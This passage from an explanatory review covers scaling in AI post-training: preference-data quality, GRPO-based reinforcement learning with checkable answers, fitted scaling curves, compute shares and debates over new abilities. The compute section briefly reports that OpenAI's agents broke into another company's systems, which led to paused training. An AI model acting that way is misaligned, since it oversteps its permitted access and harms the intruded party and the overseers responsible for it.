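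The strongest evidence for quality over quantity comes from selecting pairs. Researchers had a language model rate how well each step of a solution followed from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in rating worked as well as training on all 16,500, or better. But DPO may need few pairs, as in the Olmo 3 experiments, so the value of the selection depends on how well 5,000 random pairs would do.

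### Repairing prompts instead of discarding them

Unclear prompts weaken preference data before anyone labels it. If a prompt leaves out the text it refers to, for example, both responses may be useless, and a model learns little from the label comparing them. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) sampled several responses to each of 1,500 prompts and scored them with a reward model. Clearer prompts raised the scores of both the best and the worst responses.

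They then repaired weak prompts in a set of 32,000. If either of two responses to a prompt scored below a threshold, GPT-4o identified faults such as vagueness or missing information and rewrote the prompt, up to three times. Each rewrite cost about a quarter of a cent. People judged that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the original task.

| Data for DPO on Llama-3-8B | MT-Bench win rate | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length |
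|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 39.7% | 11.9% |
| Weak prompts removed | 34.1% | 9.0% |
| Prompts paraphrased | 33.8% | 9.8% |
| Weak prompts repaired | 47.8% | 18.8% |

Removing weak prompts gave worse results than keeping them, perhaps because the remaining prompts were fewer and less varied. Variety also helped in Hou and colleagues' mathematics experiments. Paraphrasing didn't help either, so the improvement seems to come from fixing specific faults.

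The results were less consistent when the model generated new pairs during training. Repairing prompts improved most measures with two of the three methods, but several scores fell with the third, which used a separate reward model to label the pairs. In the main experiment, the same reward model chose which prompts to repair and labelled the final pairs. The improvement may therefore reflect that model's biases as well as clearer prompts, and confirming the improvement would require human judges.

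### When more pairs help

Whether data is good also depends on whose preferences the developer wants to predict. The Skywork team trained a separate reward model on each popular public dataset. The one trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes averaged 61.7% over seven benchmarks, among the lower scores. But it was right on 69.4% of the pairs in a test made from votes on the same site, more than any of the others. A model trained on all the datasets combined was right on 65.5%.

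A set of 55,000 Arena votes had given 67.1% on the same test. The two sets may differ in more than size, and some votes may also appear in the test, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding votes. Still, it suggests that extra votes can improve predictions of subjective preferences when they come from the right people. The 15 million forum votes used for WorldPM had not improved those predictions.

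The Skywork results also suggest that more data helps once the data is clean. Filtering with human guidance raised the average on six benchmarks from 71 to 79 with fewer than a million pairs. The final model, trained on 26 million pairs, averages about 86 on the same benchmarks, though some of that gain may come from better filtering, since it used a later version of the collection. Uncurated pairs gave no comparable improvement at any size, so quality seems more like a requirement for quantity to help than a substitute for it.

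Even with curated pairs, the average score rose slowly, by seven points over about 25 million extra pairs, or 0.28 points per million. Automatically filtering a million pairs would cost roughly $10,000 at Skywork's assumed price. The team suggests that developers stop adding data when another million curated pairs raises the average by less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points. By that rule, the team would probably have stopped well before 26 million pairs.

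## Does post-training scale when answers can be checked?

In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is right, so developers can train a model without asking anyone which of two responses is better. In this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check replaces the reward model.

### One problem, sixteen solutions

Suppose a model is asked to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5, and 6 multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The model writes 16 solutions. Four end in 47, and most of the others end in 53 because they count the 6 shared numbers twice.

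A program compares each final answer with the stored one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. A widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) turns these rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages. The model moves on to other problems and later writes new solutions to this one.

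If only one of the 16 solutions were correct, its advantage would be 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 were correct or all were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

An automatic check removes the need for human labels. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote 16 solutions to each of 512 problems per training step, for 200 steps. This produced 1.6 million graded solutions from only 48,000 problems, more than the 1.4 million human comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2. The grades are also always for the current policy's own responses, and a correct check leaves much less room for overoptimisation than a reward model does.

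People or machines still have to produce problems that have reliable answers. Checking only the final answer also can't separate a sound solution from a lucky guess. Many tasks, such as giving career advice, writing an essay or choosing the tone of a reply, have no answer that a simple program can check, so for these developers still need human judgement or a model that imitates it.

### Fitted laws for computation and data

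Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Their test loss is the share of 500 held-out problems that a model gets wrong. At each model size it followed a power law,

log L = −k × log X + E

where L is the test loss, X is either computation or the number of training problems, and E is a constant for that model size. The exponent k measures how efficiently the model learns, and it depends on the number of parameters N:

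k = K / (1 + N₀/N)

K is the highest value k can reach, and N₀ is the model size at which k is half of K. A model four times as large as N₀ has 80% of the maximum efficiency, and one eight times as large has 89%, so each doubling adds less. In the experiments, efficiency rose only slowly beyond 32 billion parameters. With equal computation, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one at first, because each training step needed less computation and it could take more of them.

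Constants fitted to the models with up to 32 billion parameters predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's learning curve well. Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters followed the same kind of curve, but the largest Llama solved only about 50% of the held-out problems, compared with about 59% for the largest Qwen.

The law for data is harder to interpret than the one for computation, because a model that works through more problems also takes more training steps. To separate the two effects, Tan and colleagues kept the total number of problems processed the same but drew them from smaller and smaller sets. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, while using each one 100 times led to overfitting. Mathematics problems can probably be reused more times than pre-training text or preference pairs because the model writes new solutions to them each time.

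The models improved mainly on tasks similar to their training material. They did better on both easier and harder mathematics tests but barely improved on programming or science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

### Curves with a ceiling

If the power law held indefinitely, a model with enough computation would eventually solve almost every problem. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that progress stopped well short of that. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a dense model with 8 billion parameters and about 52,000 mathematics problems, and combined the best of the methods they tested into a recipe called ScaleRL. They described progress with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

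R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of correct answers after computation C, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, with a B of 1.7 and a ceiling of 0.645. With this B, the model makes 24% of its total gain after using half of M, 76% after twice M and 98% after ten times M.

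Pre-training researchers would normally fit a power law, which can also have a ceiling:

R = A − D/C^B

D is a constant here. When C is much larger than M, the sigmoid turns into exactly this formula, so the two curves differ mainly in the early part of training. That difference matters when a developer wants to predict the end of a run from its beginning. Khatri and colleagues fitted both curves to the first half of the longest run, which levelled off near 0.65:

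| Part of the run used for the fit | Ceiling from the power law | Ceiling from the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1.00 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 0.74 | 0.645 |

The test is slightly biased towards the sigmoid, because the researchers searched for its ceiling only between 0.45 and 0.80, which ruled out a ceiling of 1. But the sigmoid closely predicted the second half of the run, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the first half.

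Late in the run, the gap between the model's score and its ceiling halves each time computation grows by 50%. Under the corrected Chinchilla equation, halving the avoidable loss takes about 49 times as much computation. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the score is a share of correct answers rather than a loss. Still, a developer who keeps extending one reinforcement-learning run will soon see almost no further improvement.

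A developer can raise the ceiling by changing the set-up. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer solutions also raised the ceiling, though both slowed early progress. A larger model also helped: Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, beat the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning computation. Changing the number of solutions per problem between 8 and 32 made almost no difference when the total batch size stayed the same.

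Tan and colleagues may have found no ceiling because their runs ended before the curve flattened. An experiment by Cheng and colleagues shows how easily this can happen. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of two runs: a sigmoid, which levels off, and a log-linear curve, which rises by the same number of points with each doubling of computation. Both fitted almost perfectly. When the runs continued to step 350, nearly doubling the computation, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while one also trained on programming began to level off, as the sigmoid predicted. A close fit to the first half of a run therefore doesn't show whether a ceiling is near. Predictions were also less reliable on programming and planning tests than on mathematics.

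### Targeted text or a larger model

The text used in pre-training can affect how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, then applied reinforcement learning. The gain was small on MATH, a set of competition problems. To try to increase it, they trained two new models from scratch. One had 4 billion parameters and was trained on the same text. The other still had 1 billion parameters but was trained on an extra 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning.

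The larger model started and finished with higher scores than the original small one, but reinforcement learning raised its score by no more than it had raised the small model's. The extra text substantially increased the gain from reinforcement learning. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the extra text added 20% to the pre-training computation, while the larger model needed four times as much.

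This is evidence that the content of the text can matter more than the number of parameters, at least for small models. But the added text was chosen for its relevance to the test, and the experiment had no control with 10 billion extra tokens of ordinary text, so it can't separate the effect of the subject matter from that of longer training. The result also concerns the gain from reinforcement learning rather than the final score.

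### How much computation goes into reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pre-training computation according to Khatri and colleagues. For InstructGPT, the share for post-training was below 2%.

The amount of computation used for reinforcement learning then rose quickly. OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. A tenfold increase from DeepSeek's share would bring reinforcement learning to more than a third of the computation used for pre-training. This is only an illustration, because the OpenAI and xAI figures compare each model with the previous one and don't show reinforcement learning's share of total computation.

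OpenAI's more recent statements about its RL training also give neither the number of chips nor the FLOP used. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that its "largest planned frontier RL run" was on hold while it tested its safeguards. It had paused some training after its agents broke into another company's systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the run on 28 August under stricter safety and security requirements. "Largest" here compares the run only with other RL runs, so it may still be smaller than OpenAI's largest pre-training run.

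Chip makers now compete on reinforcement learning too. The MLPerf results of November 2026 include a new test that uses GRPO to train Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. Google calls it the first MLPerf test of reinforcement learning for agents, and reports that 640 of its chips reached the target accuracy on programming tasks in 18 minutes. In *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, Koparkar (2026) notes that NVIDIA was the only chip maker with results on every test in the round.

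This test gains less from extra chips than pre-training does. Hardwareluxx suspects that the work is hard to divide or requires too much communication, and doubts that the chips are at fault. One likely difficulty is that a model has to write its solutions one token at a time before it can learn from them. In Khatri and colleagues' standard set-up, 64 of 80 chips wrote solutions and 16 updated the model. Waiting for the longest solutions would leave many chips idle, so Khatri and colleagues ran writing and learning at the same time. Google did the same in the MLPerf test and reports its training chips waited less than 3% of the time.

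### New abilities or old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They usually test this with Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If the trained model does better on the first attempt but the original model solves as many problems when both have 1,024 attempts, training may have only made the model use familiar methods more often.

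Suppose the original model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average success on the first attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only the first.

Cheng and colleagues found this pattern in most of their comparisons, especially in mathematics, which agrees with an earlier study by Yue and others (2025). BoxNet, a reasoning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, was an exception. Training on mathematics raised success on the first attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts (Pass@1024) from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming contest problems, whether Pass@1024 rose or fell depended on whether the model was trained on mathematics alone or on mathematics plus code.

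The main evidence for new abilities comes from longer training. Liu and others (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps. According to Khatri and colleagues, the model found ways of solving problems that went beyond those of the original model.

Cheng and colleagues looked for such methods directly. They used a language model to identify the approach in each of 16 solutions from the original Qwen model and 16 from the trained one, on each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer approaches per question, an average of 2.66 compared with 3.24, but 12.7% of its solutions used an approach found in none of the original model's 16 solutions to the same question. One question asked where one pattern occurs close to another in a text. All 16 original solutions compared the positions pair by pair, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used binary search, which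 repeatedly halves the list of positions to search.

Sixteen solutions are too few to show that an approach is new. If the original model used binary search 5% of the time, a sample of 16 would miss it in 44% of cases. Solving more problems within 1,024 attempts doesn't prove that a model has learned a new approach either. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024, and if training raises its success rate to 1%, it will almost certainly succeed. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often a model uses its existing approaches can raise or lower Pass@N without adding new ones.

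Bansal and colleagues offer another explanation for the conflicting results. Developers usually fine-tune a model on example solutions before reinforcement learning. When the team did this on grade-school problems, reinforcement learning raised success on the first attempt but lowered success within 32 attempts. When they skipped the fine-tuning, both rose. After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, direct reinforcement learning raised first-attempt success from about 2% to 18%. They conclude that fine-tuning, rather than reinforcement learning, narrows what a model can do.

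Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Cheng and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained Qwen model and still saw Pass@1024 fall on some mathematics tests. Part of the small model's improvement may also have come just from learning the question-and-answer format. Before training, it could not follow that format reliably, so the researchers had to include eight worked examples in the prompt. The reported figures also leave out some of the runs that started earliest in pre-training, which failed to improve.

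The evidence fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses methods it already has. For a user, this can still amount to a new ability, since a solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts is of little use. It is harder to test whether training can also create a new method, because no finite sample proves that the original model lacked it. A researcher could pre-train a model on text that excludes a particular method and then see whether reinforcement learning produces it.

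### What checked answers imply for preference data

These experiments show that post-training can make good use of much more computation. None of them varied the number of human preference labels, so they don't show whether more labels would help too. They also hardly increased the number of problems. Khatri and colleagues' 16,000-hour runs went over the same 52,000 problems about ten times.

Checked answers are also a much better signal than human labels, because a sound check gives the same result every time and takes almost no effort to repeat. A reward model can also score new responses with little effort, but its mistakes limit the gain, as they seem to have done in ByteDance's experiment with extra prompts. Training on mathematics often failed to improve even programming, so success with checked answers is a poor reason to expect better advice or writing.

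Khatri and colleagues raised a performance ceiling without adding any training problems, so a plateau in a preference experiment may also come from the training method rather than the labels. To test the effect of the labels, a researcher could train reward models on 10,000, 100,000 and one million human comparisons, run the same well-tuned reinforcement learning against each, and have people judge the resulting assistants at several points in training. If the ceiling fitted to their judgments rose with the number of comparisons, the extra labels would be responsible.
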